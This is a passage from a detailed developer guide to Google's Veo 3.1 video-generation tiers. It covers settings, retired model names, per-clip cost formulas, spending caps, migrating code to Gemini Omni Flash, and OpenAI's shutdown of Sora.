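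A finished job doesn't always contain a video, because Google's safety filters can block the video after generation has started. The short program above would then crash at `generated_videos[0]`. Production code should check for a video first and show the user a message if the clip was blocked.

### Settings, watermarks and people

These are the names in Google's guide for direct web requests to the Gemini API. Python uses underscores instead of capitals, so `aspectRatio` becomes `aspect_ratio`.

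| Name | What it controls | Values or rule |
|---|---|---|
| `aspectRatio` | Shape of the picture | `16:9` (default) or `9:16` |
| `resolution` | Size of the picture | `720p` (default), `1080p` or `4k`, but no `4k` for Lite |
| `durationSeconds` | Length | 4, 6 or 8 |
| `personGeneration` | Which people may appear | `allow_all` or `allow_adult`, depending on input and region |
| `image` | Opening frame | One image |
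| `lastFrame` | Closing frame | Needs `image` as well |
| `referenceImages` | Appearance of a character or product | Up to three images |
| `video` | Clip to extend | A clip from an earlier Veo job |

Setting the length and resolution in every request is safer than relying on the defaults, because both affect the price. Prompts should be in English. Google hasn't evaluated other languages, although they may work.

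The permitted value of `personGeneration` depends on the region and the type of request. In the EU and the other regions with stricter rules on showing people, every request must use `allow_adult`. Elsewhere, text prompts and extensions accept only `allow_all`, while requests that start from images accept only `allow_adult`. A program that runs in both kinds of region therefore can't use one fixed value for text prompts. Anyone moving to Agent Platform should check the permitted values there.

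Google puts an invisible SynthID watermark in every Veo video to identify it as AI-generated. Anyone with the file can check for the watermark on Google's verification platform, and Google lists no setting that turns the watermark off. An agency that delivers Veo footage should assume the client can find out that it was AI-generated.

### What speaks for each platform

The Gemini API is easier to start with because a developer only has to create a key in AI Studio and add credit. The minimum purchase has been $5 since September, when Tech Dev Notes recorded a cut from $10. Agent Platform requires a Google Cloud project with billing turned on and permission for the program to use it, which can take a newcomer an afternoon to set up. The Gemini API is normally the better choice for a prototype, unless the model is no longer available there.

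In March 2026, the Gemini API also began accepting requests for standard Veo 3.1 in OpenAI's format, so programs already written for OpenAI's video interface could use the model, according to Intertwinesys' *google gemini api ai studio* (2026). These requests used `veo-3.1-generate-preview`, so the shutdown would affect them too.

On Agent Platform, all three tiers run only in `us-central1`, in Iowa, so a company that has to process its data in Europe can't meet that requirement with Veo 3.1 on the platform. For other users far from Iowa, the distance adds little time to a job that already takes at least several seconds.

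The quota is 50 per minute for each model in each region. Google Cloud gives the unit as "tokens" but describes the quota as a limit on prediction requests. It is much more likely to mean 50 requests, since a single prompt can be longer than 50 tokens. A steady 50 requests a minute would be 72,000 a day, which is more than most products need, but a burst can still exceed the limit. If 500 users request a video in the same minute, the last of them will wait about ten minutes for their jobs to start, unless Google has granted a higher quota. Veo runs in only one region, so a developer can't get around the limit by spreading requests over several, and an app that expects bursts needs a queue.

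Security is the strongest reason for a large company to choose Agent Platform, but it applies only to standard and Fast. Google Cloud lists four controls for those tiers:

- data residency, which is a commitment about where Google stores the customer's data
- customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK), which let the customer revoke access to stored data
- VPC Service Controls (VPC-SC), which put a boundary around a company's cloud services to stop data from leaking out
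- Access Transparency (AXT), which logs what Google's own staff do with the customer's data

It lists none of the four for Lite. A bank or hospital whose rules require any of them should start with Fast, even if Lite's video quality would be good enough.

Lite's preview terms are otherwise fairly generous. Customers can use it in production, show its output to third parties, and process personal data under Google Cloud's usual data-processing addendum. But Google Cloud's *Veo 3* warns that products not yet generally available may have limited support and that changes to them may break compatibility. A business that would lose money during an outage has reason to pay for Fast.

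An existing contract with Google Cloud doesn't carry over to the Gemini API, which Google Cloud describes as a separate offering with its own terms. A legal team that has approved one platform still has to review the other.

### How a wrong name fails

Several Veo names that still appear in old tutorials stopped working on Agent Platform in 2026. The table lists the current replacement for each.

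| Old name | End date on Agent Platform | Name to use now |
|---|---|---|
| `veo-2.0-generate-exp` | April 2, 2026 | `veo-3.1-generate-001` |
| `veo-2.0-generate-preview` | April 2, 2026 | `veo-3.1-generate-001` |
| `veo-3.0-generate-preview` | April 2, 2026 | `veo-3.1-generate-001` |
| `veo-3.0-fast-generate-preview` | April 2, 2026 | `veo-3.1-fast-generate-001` |
| `veo-3.1-generate-preview` | April 2, 2026 | `veo-3.1-generate-001` |
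| `veo-3.1-fast-generate-preview` | April 2, 2026 | `veo-3.1-fast-generate-001` |
| `veo-2.0-generate-001` | June 30, 2026 | `veo-3.1-generate-001` |
| `veo-3.0-generate-001` | June 30, 2026 | `veo-3.1-generate-001` |
| `veo-3.0-fast-generate-001` | June 30, 2026 | `veo-3.1-fast-generate-001` |

In April, Google advised users of the Veo 3 preview names to switch to `veo-3.0-generate-001` and its Fast equivalent. Those names lasted another 89 days, so anyone who followed this advice had to switch again.

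The last three names in the table also had a June 30 shutdown date in the Gemini API. Tech Dev Notes recorded in September that Google had updated the Veo 2 page to confirm the model's shutdown. Google offered Gemini API users the choice of switching to the Veo 3.1 preview names or moving to Agent Platform. Developers who chose the preview names faced another deadline in October.

A request with an unavailable model name normally fails at once with an error, usually 404 ("not found"), instead of returning an operation name. No job starts, so there is nothing to poll and no webhook message will come. Someone who sends `veo-3.1-generate-preview` to Agent Platform may conclude that Google has withdrawn standard Veo 3.1, when only the name is wrong. Google offered `veo-3.1-generate-001` only through Agent Platform, but it is easy to try it in the Gemini API by mistake because Veo 3's `-001` names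 used to work there.

Other errors need a different response. In the Gemini API, 402 means the prepaid credit has run out and 429 means too many requests, according to Tech Dev Notes, which cites Google's documentation. A program should retry after a 429, waiting longer each time. Retrying a discontinued model name will never work, and code that treats all errors alike can repeat the request indefinitely while the user waits.

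Resellers also set their own cutoff dates. Leonardo, which offers Veo through its own API, announced in *Deprecations & Changes* (2026) that requests using a Veo preview name would fail after May 13, nearly six weeks after Google Cloud's date. It dropped Veo 3 on June 29, a day before Google, so its customers had to follow its notices as well as Google's.

Google has started to reroute requests for some retired models to newer ones instead of rejecting them. According to the notice that Releasebot copied, requests for `gemini-omni-1.1-flash` have gone to version 1.2 since December 3, at the newer model's rates. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that rerouting is worse for developers than a shutdown, because the program keeps getting successful replies from a different model at a different price. Google has not announced rerouting for Veo, and it seems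 unlikely because Gemini Omni Flash uses a different interface.

Changing the model name may not be enough to fix an old program, so each old setting needs checking against the new model. Veo 3.1 can't make the five-second clips that Veo 2 could. In the Gemini API, it also lacks Veo 2's `dont_allow` value, which kept people out of the video altogether.

Developers who keep the model name in a configuration file on their server can switch all users to a new model with one edit. A phone app with the name written into its code keeps sending the old name until the user installs an update, which is a problem when Google gives 22 days' notice.

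## Budgeting a project and checking the bill

Google charges for every second it generates, including the seconds nobody uses. A budget should therefore start from the cost of a clip that someone keeps:

**cost per kept clip = per-second rate × seconds ÷ acceptance rate**

The per-second rate is the price for the chosen tier, resolution and sound setting. "Seconds" means the length of the clip Google generates, even if only part of it is used. For any 1080p clip in the Gemini API, that is eight. The acceptance rate is the number of clips kept divided by the number delivered. Clips that Google's filters block don't count in either number if Google doesn't charge for them.

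A developer who makes 100 eight-second clips with Lite at 720p pays $40, or $0.40 per clip. If only 25 are good enough to use, each usable clip costs $1.60, which is the $0.40 price divided by the 25% success rate.

The formula gives an average, so it works better for a large batch than for a single shot. At a 25% acceptance rate, a usable clip takes four attempts on average, but about one shot in ten will still have nothing usable after eight. This assumes each attempt has the same chance of success. If the model can't handle a prompt at all, more attempts won't help, and rewriting the prompt early is cheaper.

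The table applies the formula to 10,000 eight-second clips at 720p, or 80,000 seconds of video.

| Tier | 10,000 clips generated | 10,000 clips kept, if half are usable | 10,000 generated without sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | $4,000 | $8,000 | $2,400 |
| Fast, before April 7 | $12,000 | $24,000 | – |
| Fast, now | $8,000 | $16,000 | $6,400 |
| Standard | $32,000 | $64,000 | $16,000 |

The first column of prices fits an app that gives each user one clip, regardless of quality. The second is closer to what an agency would pay if a person approved every clip. The last column applies only on Agent Platform.

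### When rejected clips cancel Lite's lower price

Lite costs more than Fast per usable clip if too many of its clips have to be thrown away. Lite is cheaper when its acceptance rate divided by Fast's is greater than its per-second price divided by Fast's. Clip length doesn't affect the comparison as long as it's the same for both models.

| Comparison | 720p | 1080p |
|---|---|---|
| Lite against Fast, before April 7 | 33% | 53% |
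| Lite against Fast, now | 50% | 67% |
| Lite against Fast, now, without sound | 37.5% | 50% |
| Lite against standard | 12.5% | 20% |
| Fast against standard | 25% | 30% |

These figures are shares of the more expensive tier's acceptance rate. If 60 of every 100 Fast clips are usable, Lite has to produce more than 30 usable clips per 100 at 720p, or more than 40 at 1080p.

The April price cut could change which model is cheaper per usable clip. Suppose 60% of Fast clips and 35% of Lite clips are usable. Before the cut, a usable eight-second Fast clip cost $2.00 at both 720p and 1080p. Lite was cheaper, at $1.14 for 720p and $1.83 for 1080p. Fast now costs $1.33 at 720p and $1.60 at 1080p, so Lite is still cheaper at 720p but Fast is cheaper at 1080p.

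Viewers rated Lite and Fast almost equally in blind comparisons, so Lite is unlikely to produce only half as many usable clips as Fast on ordinary prompts. Lite is more likely to fall short of the 1080p threshold, especially on difficult prompts.

A small test may not show which model to choose. If 30 of 50 Fast clips and 20 of 50 Lite clips are usable, Lite's acceptance rate is 67% of Fast's, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 45% to 100%. That is enough evidence to choose Lite at 720p, but not enough to decide between the two at 1080p.

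The formula also leaves out the cost of reviewing clips. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each clip, every clip costs another 25 cents, whether or not anyone keeps it. For eight-second clips with sound, this raises the thresholds for Lite against Fast to 62% at 720p and 74% at 1080p.

### Drafting on one tier and finishing on another

You can also save money by drafting on Lite and using standard Veo 3.1 only for the final clip. Ten eight-second drafts on Lite at 720p cost $4.00, and one final clip on standard at 1080p costs $3.20, or $7.20 in total. Making all eleven clips on standard would cost $35.20.

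That comparison slightly overstates the savings from drafting on Lite. Standard costs the same at 720p and 1080p, so someone working only on standard could make all ten drafts at 1080p and use the best as the final clip, for a total of $32.00. The Lite total also includes only one attempt at the final clip, and three attempts would raise it to $13.60. Drafting on Lite still saves money unless the final clip takes nine or more attempts.

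Ten clips on Lite at 1080p cost $6.40, and the best of them may be good enough. Finishing on standard is worth the extra money only if the client would notice the improvement or the project needs 4K.

Standard and Lite are different models, so the final clip will show different footage from the chosen draft, perhaps with another face, room or camera move, even if the prompt and random noise are the same. According to Google's guide, setting a seed, a number that fixes the random starting point, only slightly improves repeatability for Veo 3 models and doesn't guarantee the same result even on one model.

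Using a frame from the draft as the first frame of the final clip preserves the opening composition, the lighting, and the appearance of whatever is visible at that moment, but not how people move, how they deliver their lines, or what comes into view later. Adding the draft's last frame also sets where the shot ends, but the model still generates everything in between. In *Veo 3 API*, a post on Google's forum, a developer found that a last frame seemed to work only with eight-second clips, so shorter shots need a test first.

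Starting the final clip from a frame of the draft can also cause problems. A 720p frame has less than half the pixels of a 1080p frame, so it may lack fine detail. A misspelled label in the draft will probably stay misspelled. Google allows only adults in clips that start from an image, so a scene with children that began as a text prompt can't be finished this way.

Still images are a cheaper way to draft if the main uncertainty is how the shot should look. On November 30, Google Cloud listed images from Nano Banana 2.1, one of Google's image models, at about five cents each for roughly four megapixels, more than a 1080p frame needs. Ten stills and one final clip on standard would cost about $3.70. Stills have no movement or sound, so a shot that depends on either needs video drafts.

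### Charges that surprised users

AI Studio mislabeled Lite's per-second price as a price per video. According to *Veo 3.1 Lite pricing shows "$0.05 per video"*, a complaint on Google's forum, the model selection panel listed the output price as $0.05 per video at 720p. The user generated one eight-second clip and paid $0.40, which was the correct charge at $0.05 per second.

Google replied that it was looking into how to make the display better reflect the price. As of November 22, 2026, no one in the thread had reported a fix. A similar label for standard Veo 3.1 caused the confusion in *The documentation for Veo 3.1 using table is incostient*. Someone who took that label literally and budgeted $40 for 100 eight-second clips would have owed $320.

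Trying out prompts in AI Studio can also cost money. According to Google's *Billing* guide, AI Studio is free until the user links a paid API key, and Google then charges for use with that key. A colleague who experiments with Veo there using the app's key therefore adds to the app's bill.

Users also complained that they couldn't turn sound off in AI Studio. Google's Python library includes a `generate_audio` setting, but it works only with Agent Platform, as *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share* reports. The developer in that case was discarding Veo's soundtrack and adding narration afterwards.

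Agent Platform charges the silent rate if the request's `config` includes `"generate_audio": False`. This saves $1.60 on an eight-second standard clip and 16 cents on a Lite or Fast clip at 720p. The developer in *Veo 3 API* used an Agent Platform model name but still got an error that the Gemini API doesn't support the setting. The most likely cause is a client set up for the wrong platform, so the line that creates the client is the first thing to check.

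#### Blocked and failed clips

In the Gemini API, Google doesn't charge for a video that it blocks, but the attempt still uses quota, which can matter more than money to a small developer. *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share* describes a developer limited to ten Veo requests a day. One animated scene, set in the 1940s, failed three times because of a problem with its audio, even after the developer removed everyone but the main character. Those attempts used 30% of the day's quota. If seven of ten requests produce a clip and half of those are usable, the developer ends the day with three or four usable clips, whatever the budget.

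The rules for Agent Platform are less clear about blocked videos. Google Cloud charges only for requests that return code 200 (success), but a request can successfully start a Veo job whose video Google's filters later block. Under another general rule on the same price page, Google Cloud charges only for the input when it filters a response. Veo has no separate input price, so a blocked clip should probably be free.

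In the thread *Veo 3.1 Fast: Billing and HTTP response codes when safety filters trigger*, a developer asked Google about billing for prompts blocked before generation, videos blocked afterwards, and videos returned with parts missing. The thread contains no answer. For anyone whose prompts often trigger the filters, it is worth comparing a day's blocked jobs with the bill before starting a large batch.

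### Spend caps and their delay

Google added several spending controls to the Gemini API in the three weeks before it released Lite. According to its release notes, it introduced spending caps for individual projects on March 12, caps for billing accounts on March 16, and prepaid billing on March 23. All three still matter to anyone who uses other Gemini API models, even if Veo is no longer available there.

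A project cap is a monthly dollar limit that the developer sets on AI Studio's Spend page. Stephen and Babar (2026) explained in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that the cap takes effect about ten minutes after spending reaches the limit, and that the developer pays for anything spent in the meantime. A faulty program that requested 50 eight-second clips a minute at 720p could spend another $200 on Lite in those ten minutes, $400 on Fast or $1,600 on standard. A quota of ten requests a day would limit the overrun on standard to $32.

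The delay has worried developers. One reported that charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes, even after they had deleted every API key, according to PPC Land's *google finally adds gemini api spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. *Feature Request*, a post on Google's forum, called the delay an unacceptable risk for students and small companies and asked for prepaid credit with a cap that works instantly.

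Prepaid credit is the closest thing to such a cap, but it doesn't stop spending instantly either. Google warns that the balance can go negative, and it deducts the shortfall from the next purchase. Credit works as a limit only if automatic reloading is off or has a monthly maximum. Unused credit expires after 12 months and is normally non-refundable. It also can't pay for Agent Platform, so a developer who bought credit for Veo and has to move there can spend the rest only on other Gemini API models.

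The account caps depend on a customer's payment history. In August, Google listed these:

| Usage tier | How an account qualifies | Monthly cap | Eight-second Lite clips at 720p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Active billing account | $250 | 625 |
| Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since first payment | $2,000 | 5,000 |
| Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | 50,000 or more |

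A new customer couldn't have made 10,000 Lite clips in the first month without asking Google for a higher cap. When an account reaches its cap, Google pauses the Gemini API for every project on that account until the first of the next month. Running out of prepaid credit also stops every project until the customer buys more. An experiment can therefore take a live product offline, so it makes sense to give experiments their own project with a low cap.

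Caps can also block legitimate work. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a user of Google's image models reported 15 hours of errors, although AI Studio showed spending of only ¥9,089. Error 429 can also mean too many requests, and Samuel_Sombo, in *Unsuccesful API calls billed on my account*, got it when prepaid credit ran out. Code that retries after a 429 should check the error message first, because waiting a minute won't help if the problem is a cap or an empty balance.

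These caps and prepaid plans belong to the Gemini API. On Agent Platform, a program running at the quota of 50 requests a minute would spend $20 a minute on eight-second Lite clips at 720p and $160 on standard, if each request produced one clip. The program should therefore enforce its own limit, as in this example:

```python
RATES = {("lite", "720p"): 0.05, ("lite", "1080p"): 0.08,
         ("fast", "720p"): 0.10, ("fast", "1080p"): 0.12}
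budget = 200.00
committed = 0.00

def reserve(tier, resolution, seconds):
    global committed
    cost = RATES[(tier, resolution)] * seconds
    if committed + cost > budget:
        raise RuntimeError("Video budget used up")
    committed += cost
```

Calling `reserve` before each request stops the program before it goes over budget, without waiting for Google's billing data. A real app should keep the total in a database, so that it survives a restart and all the app's servers share it.

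### Comparing the bill with the work

To check the bill, a developer needs a record of what the program requested. For each job, the record should include the operation name, time, tier, resolution, length and sound setting, and whether a video arrived. If it also shows whether anyone kept the clip, the developer can calculate the acceptance rate for the next budget.

A user can check the price before a large batch by generating one clip and waiting for its charge to appear. Google says the cost graphs in AI Studio can take up to 24 hours to update, and costs sometimes take longer to reach the Google Cloud console. Grouping the console's billing report by SKU (Google's term for a separately priced item) separates video from other charges.

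If the total looks wrong, working out how many clips it would cover can help find the error. In the 2025 thread *Veo-3.0-generate-001 & veo-3.0-fast-generate-001 pricing*, evenflow reported making two eight-second clips with Veo 3 and one with Veo 3 Fast. They should have cost $7.60 at the rates of the time, but the bill was $13.20, the exact price of three clips from each model. The usage page also seemed to show three of each, so Google had apparently applied the right rates to six clips instead of three. The thread doesn't explain the extra clips, but a program that repeats requests could produce the same pattern, and a log of operation names would reveal the repeats.

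Getting a disputed charge corrected can be slow. In *Google AI studio with Api key*, F1lou reported what looked like charges for failed Veo 3 videos, some of which had run for eight minutes or more before failing. A reply on Google's forum recommended contacting billing support, but billing support had just referred F1lou to the forum.

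## Staying with Veo 3.1 or moving to another model

Gemini Omni Flash, Google's newer video model, now costs less per second than Fast at every resolution both offer, but more than Lite. Switching would therefore lower the price for Fast customers, but not for most Lite customers. Moving means rewriting the code that requests a video, and Google replaces Omni versions every few months.

Developers who used Veo through the Gemini API probably have to move either to Agent Platform, where they can keep using Veo, or to Omni, which lets them keep their Gemini API account and any prepaid credit.

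### What Omni does differently

If a Veo clip is nearly right, the developer usually changes the prompt and generates another, which may differ in every other respect too. With Omni, the developer can describe the change, such as giving a man a green coat, and the model edits the clip and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* calls this conversational editing. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, mentions using it commercially to make versions of one video for different audiences without starting over.

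Omni also accepts existing footage, up to 10 seconds in version 1.1, according to Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*, and up to 15 seconds in version 1.2, according to TrustList's software directory entry, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). It is less clear whether developers can supply a separate sound file. Google lists audio as an input in its guide and price list, but not on the model page for version 1.1.

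The two models also treat images differently. Veo uses a single image as the opening frame unless the developer marks it as a reference. With Omni, the image's role depends on the prompt. In Google's example, the developer supplies a drawing of a fish jumping out of water and asks for realistic footage that follows the movement but never shows the drawing. This is more flexible, but a shop that needs its product photograph to be the exact first frame should request that explicitly. Google's release notes list an `image_to_video` task for this.

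Consumers got access to Omni six weeks before developers did. According to Agentpedia, an AI blog, Google launched it on May 19, 2026 in the Gemini app, Flow and YouTube Shorts for paying subscribers. *Gemini Omni Flash*, a product page from the reseller Runware, describes Omni as the successor to Veo 3.1 in the Gemini app.

### Three developer versions

| Version | Release in the Gemini API | Clip length | Resolution | Price per second at 720p |
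|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | June 30, 2026 | 3 to 10 seconds | 720p | $0.10 |
| 1.1 | August 27, 2026 | 3 to 10 seconds | 360p to 4K | $0.10 |
| 1.2 | November 5, 2026 | 3 to 15 seconds | 360p to 4K | $0.07 |

The Omni preview could generate clips from text or still images and then edit them. Omni 1.1 Flash was the first generally available version. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (Nangia and Fortin, 2026) announced creative controls, which Google's release notes list as extension, a choice of resolution, and transitions between a first and a last frame. Google had recommended Veo over Omni for extension and last-frame control, so version 1.1 removed much of Veo's advantage in those features.

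Google announced longer clips, better consistency and a 30% price cut in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026). Developers can choose any whole number of seconds from three to 15, while Veo offers only four, six or eight. They can supply up to six reference images, twice Veo's limit. Each extension adds three to ten seconds, up to a total of 30, slightly less than Veo's maximum of 36 on Agent Platform. Transitions between two frames can still last only ten seconds.

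The extra length helps most with a continuous shot. Fifteen seconds at 720p cost $1.04 on Omni 1.2. On Fast, the same length requires an eight-second clip and a seven-second extension, which together cost at least $1.50, and the join may be visible.

Google's promise of better consistency is harder to assess, because TrustList found no independent test of version 1.2 when it listed the model. A buyer can run the blind test described earlier for the Veo tiers. Generating 50 eight-second Omni clips at 720p would cost about $28.

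### What the same clip costs

Google charges for Omni by the token, the unit of data its models process. A second of 720p video counts as 5,792 output tokens. Version 1.2 costs $12 per million tokens, so that second costs just under seven cents. Version 1.1 cost $17.50 per million, so the new price is 31% lower.

These are the prices of an eight-second clip with sound, at the rates that Google Cloud listed on November 30, 2026:

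| Model | 360p | 720p | 1080p | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | – | $0.40 | $0.64 | – |
| Omni 1.2 | $0.19 | $0.56 | $0.83 | $1.67 |
| Fast | – | $0.80 | $0.96 | $2.40 |
| Standard | – | $3.20 | $3.20 | $4.80 |

Before the November cut, version 1.1 cost about the same as Fast at 720p and 4K, and 27% more at 1080p. Version 1.2 is 30% cheaper than Fast at 720p and 4K, and 13% cheaper at 1080p. For 10,000 eight-second clips at 720p, moving to version 1.2 would save a Fast customer about $2,440 and cost a Lite customer about $1,560 more.

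Omni could still be cheaper per usable clip than Lite if Lite fails more often. This happens when Lite's acceptance rate is below 72% of Omni's at 720p, or below 77% at 1080p.

Buyers who don't need sound have more reason to stay with Veo. Google Cloud doesn't list a lower Omni rate for silent video, while Lite without sound costs three cents a second at 720p, less than half Omni's rate. Fast without sound costs about as much as Omni.

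Omni also charges a small amount for input. An image costs less than a fifth of a cent. Editing an eight-second clip at 720p costs about 63 cents, including up to seven cents for the original footage. Any text or reasoning the model produces costs $9 per million tokens, or about one cent per thousand. One edit costs about as much as one and a half new Lite clips, so editing is worth paying for when most of the clip is good and a new attempt would probably lose the good parts.

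### Is Lite still Google's cheapest video?

Lite is Google's cheapest general video model at 720p and 1080p. Omni 1.2 is cheaper if 360p is enough, at 2.3 cents per second of video with sound. That is less than half of Lite's lowest rate with sound, and less than its silent rate too. Gemini 3.8 Live, a model for spoken conversation, can show an animated talking avatar for about 0.6 cents per second of speech, but it can't make general scenes.

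A 360p frame has a quarter of the pixels of a 720p frame, so few people would publish 360p video. It is more useful for drafts, because developers can use Omni to upscale only the clips worth keeping. Upscaling from 360p costs about 3.5 cents a second to reach 720p and seven cents to reach 1080p.

The next table compares this method with generating every clip on Lite at full size. It gives the cost per usable eight-second clip with sound, assuming both models have the same acceptance rate.

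| Share of clips kept | Lite, 720p | Omni, upscaled to 720p | Lite, 1080p | Omni, upscaled to 1080p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0.40 | $0.46 | $0.64 | $0.74 |
| Half | $0.80 | $0.65 | $1.28 | $0.93 |
| A quarter | $1.60 | $1.02 | $2.56 | $1.30 |

Lite is cheaper for an app that gives each user one clip and discards none. Omni becomes cheaper once users reject more than about 23% of clips at 720p, or about 18% at 1080p. Rejection rates are probably higher than that in many creative projects.

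The saving depends on whether the upscaled video is good enough. An upscaler generates detail that the draft lacked, so small faces and product labels may look wrong. They are also hard to judge at 360p, so some clips that pass as drafts will fail later. Lite on Agent Platform is the better choice for someone who needs only silent 720p video, since a usable clip costs 96 cents even if three out of four clips are rejected.

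Drafting at 720p avoids some of these problems. Google produces Omni's 1080p and 4K video by upscaling anyway, and a 4K clip uses the same number of tokens whether the developer requests 4K at once or generates the clip at 720p and upscales it later. Ten drafts at 720p and one upscale to 4K cost $6.67, compared with $16.68 for ten clips made at 4K. The final clip also keeps the footage the client approved, whereas remaking a Lite draft on standard Veo 3.1 produces different footage.

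### Changing the code

Omni uses the Interactions API, which Google launched in December 2025 as a common interface to its models and agents. Changing the model name in a Veo program is therefore not enough. This is the earlier kite program rewritten for Omni, following Google's sample code:

```python
import base64
from google import genai

client = genai.Client(api_key="YOUR_KEY")

result = client.interactions.create(
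    model="gemini-omni-1.2-flash",
    input="A red kite circles over a wet street. Distant traffic.",
    response_format={"type": "video",
                     "aspect_ratio": "9:16",
                     "resolution": "720p"},
)

with open("kite.mp4", "wb") as f:
    f.write(base64.b64decode(result.output_video.data))
```

The program is shorter because it has no polling loop. It waits for the reply, then decodes the video from text into a file. A web app should run this in the background so that one slow clip doesn't delay other users. The example uses the default length, but a real program should set it, since a 15-second clip costs five times as much as a three-second one.

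| Task | In a Veo program | In an Omni program |
|---|---|---|
| Request a clip | `generate_videos` | `interactions.create` |
| Set shape and resolution | `config` | `response_format` |
| Supply first and last frames | Two named settings | Two images in the `input` list |
| Extend a clip | The `video` setting | The `extend` task or a prompt |
| Get the result | Poll, then download | Decode the video in the reply |

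Google's August release notes put the resolution setting in `video_config`, while the guide puts it in `response_format`, so developers may want to check the resolution of their first clip. The `output_video` shortcut exists only in Google's programming libraries, so a program that sends direct web requests has to find the video in the `steps` list.

That list came from a change that broke older programs. On May 6, 2026, Google announced that `steps` would replace `outputs` and that it planned to remove the old format on June 8, 33 days later. It had already renamed another field in December 2025, eight days after launch. Anyone who moves to Omni should expect to maintain the code.

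The amount of work depends on the product. A script that turns prompts into files might take an hour to convert. An app that lets users edit clips needs new screens, a way to store each conversation, and a limit on how many edits a user can make. If the change costs $3,000, a Fast customer recovers it after about 12,300 eight-second clips at 720p. A Lite customer doesn't recover it through the per-second rate and would have to save money through cheap drafts or fewer failed attempts.

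### How long each model will last

Google has kept Veo 3.1 standard and Fast running on Agent Platform since November 2025 and doesn't plan to retire them before May 2027, a planned lifespan of at least 17 months. Omni 1.1 lasted 98 days, and its users had 28 days' notice of the switch to version 1.2.

Programs written for Omni 1.1 should keep working and now cost less to run, but the new model may give a character a different face or voice from the same prompt. That matters little for one-off clips. A studio halfway through a series, or a company that must approve each model before using it, can't easily switch models every three months. Standard and Fast suit them better, at least until spring. Lite is still a preview, so they can't count on it in the same way.

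Large companies should also check Omni's status on the platform they use. Version 1.1 was generally available in the Gemini API, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* listed it as a preview on Agent Platform when it was released in August. Agent Platform offered it only through the global endpoint, which generally lets Google choose where to process a request. A company with strict rules on data location should confirm where Google will process version 1.2 requests before moving from Fast.

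### Models from other companies

Seedance, Kling, Runway and LTX are the other obvious candidates. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes Seedance, although one news report credited it to Alibaba. Kling comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, and LTX from the Israeli company Lightricks. Runway is an American company that names its models after itself. At least one of these may be worth testing, because Arena's voters ranked 14 models above standard Veo 3.1 on December 1.

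Readers can compare a rival's price with Google's by working out the cost of eight seconds at 720p with sound from the maker's own price page and noting the date. The clip has to cost less than $0.40 to beat Lite, $0.56 to beat Omni 1.2 and $0.80 to beat Fast. If the maker sells credits, the cost per second is the number of credits used per second times the price of a credit. At a cent per credit, for example, a model that used 12 credits a second would cost $0.96 for eight seconds, more than Fast.

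Several things can spoil the comparison:

- The advertised rate may be for silent video, with sound as an extra charge.
- The model may offer only certain lengths. If the choices are five and ten seconds, an eight-second shot costs as much as ten.
- Credits in a monthly plan may expire, which raises the real price for anyone who doesn't use them all.
- A reseller may charge more than the maker, or offer an older version under a similar name.

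Lightricks has published the weights of some versions of LTX, the numbers that make up the trained model, so developers can run those versions on rented hardware, subject to the licence. Nobody can then shut the model down or replace it without warning. The cost per second of video depends on how busy the hardware is. A processor that rents for $3 an hour has to average more than 60 seconds of video per paid hour, including idle hours, to beat Lite's price of five cents a second. Renting therefore suits a steady workload better than an app with a rush every evening.

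### Who should move

Developers still using the Gemini API should try Omni first. It is available there now, and they can pay for it with their existing credit. The alternative is to set up Agent Platform for a model that Google may retire next year. The main exceptions are developers who make many silent clips or need Lite's price at 720p.

On Agent Platform, Veo 3.1 Fast customers have the most reason to move to another model, because they would pay less and gain editing and longer clips. The exceptions are companies that need Google Cloud's security controls or a model that won't change before May. Lite customers who keep nearly every clip should stay, while those who reject many should test 360p drafts.

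Omni is worth testing even for customers who are happy with standard Veo 3.1. One standard clip costs nearly as much as six Omni clips at 720p, so standard has to be far more reliable, or visibly better, to justify its price.

Anyone who stays with Veo 3.1 can make a later move easier by putting the video request in a single function that takes a prompt and returns a file. Switching suppliers then requires rewriting only that function.

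## What the tiers say about Google's developer strategy

Google has explained what it wants developers to do with Lite, but not how it chose the prices. The best-supported explanation is that Google sorts customers by how much they are willing to pay. OpenAI's withdrawal from video a week earlier probably influenced the wording of the announcement more than the product. Lower running costs may have made the low prices possible, but Google hasn't published its costs or sales, so outsiders can't tell how much those savings mattered.

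### What Google said

In its launch post, Google wrote that Lite "rounds out the Veo 3.1 model family" and gives developers "flexibility based on needs". It said the Fast price cut was meant to help "even more developers to integrate video generation into their products". Google didn't mention competitors, running costs or OpenAI.

Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind wrote "video's here to stay" in a post about Lite, according to AIChief's *Google Throws Shade at OpenAI's Sora*, a summary of a report in The Verge. Li noticed the same phrase in posts by others at Google and interpreted the launch as a commitment to video after OpenAI's exit. Kilpatrick was probably alluding to OpenAI, since few people would have doubted that video was staying if a large competitor hadn't just left.

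### Why OpenAI closed Sora

Sora was OpenAI's video model and, from September 2025, an app for making and sharing short clips. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said it would close both the app and the API. It later set the closing dates as April 26 for the app and September 24 for the API in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

OpenAI attributed Sora's closure to a shortage of computing power. A spokesperson said that "as we focus and compute demand grows", the Sora researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a significant amount of computing power while all the leading AI companies were short of it. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment*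 (2026), linked the closure to a new focus on business customers and coding before a possible stock market listing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that ChatGPT wouldn't get video either.

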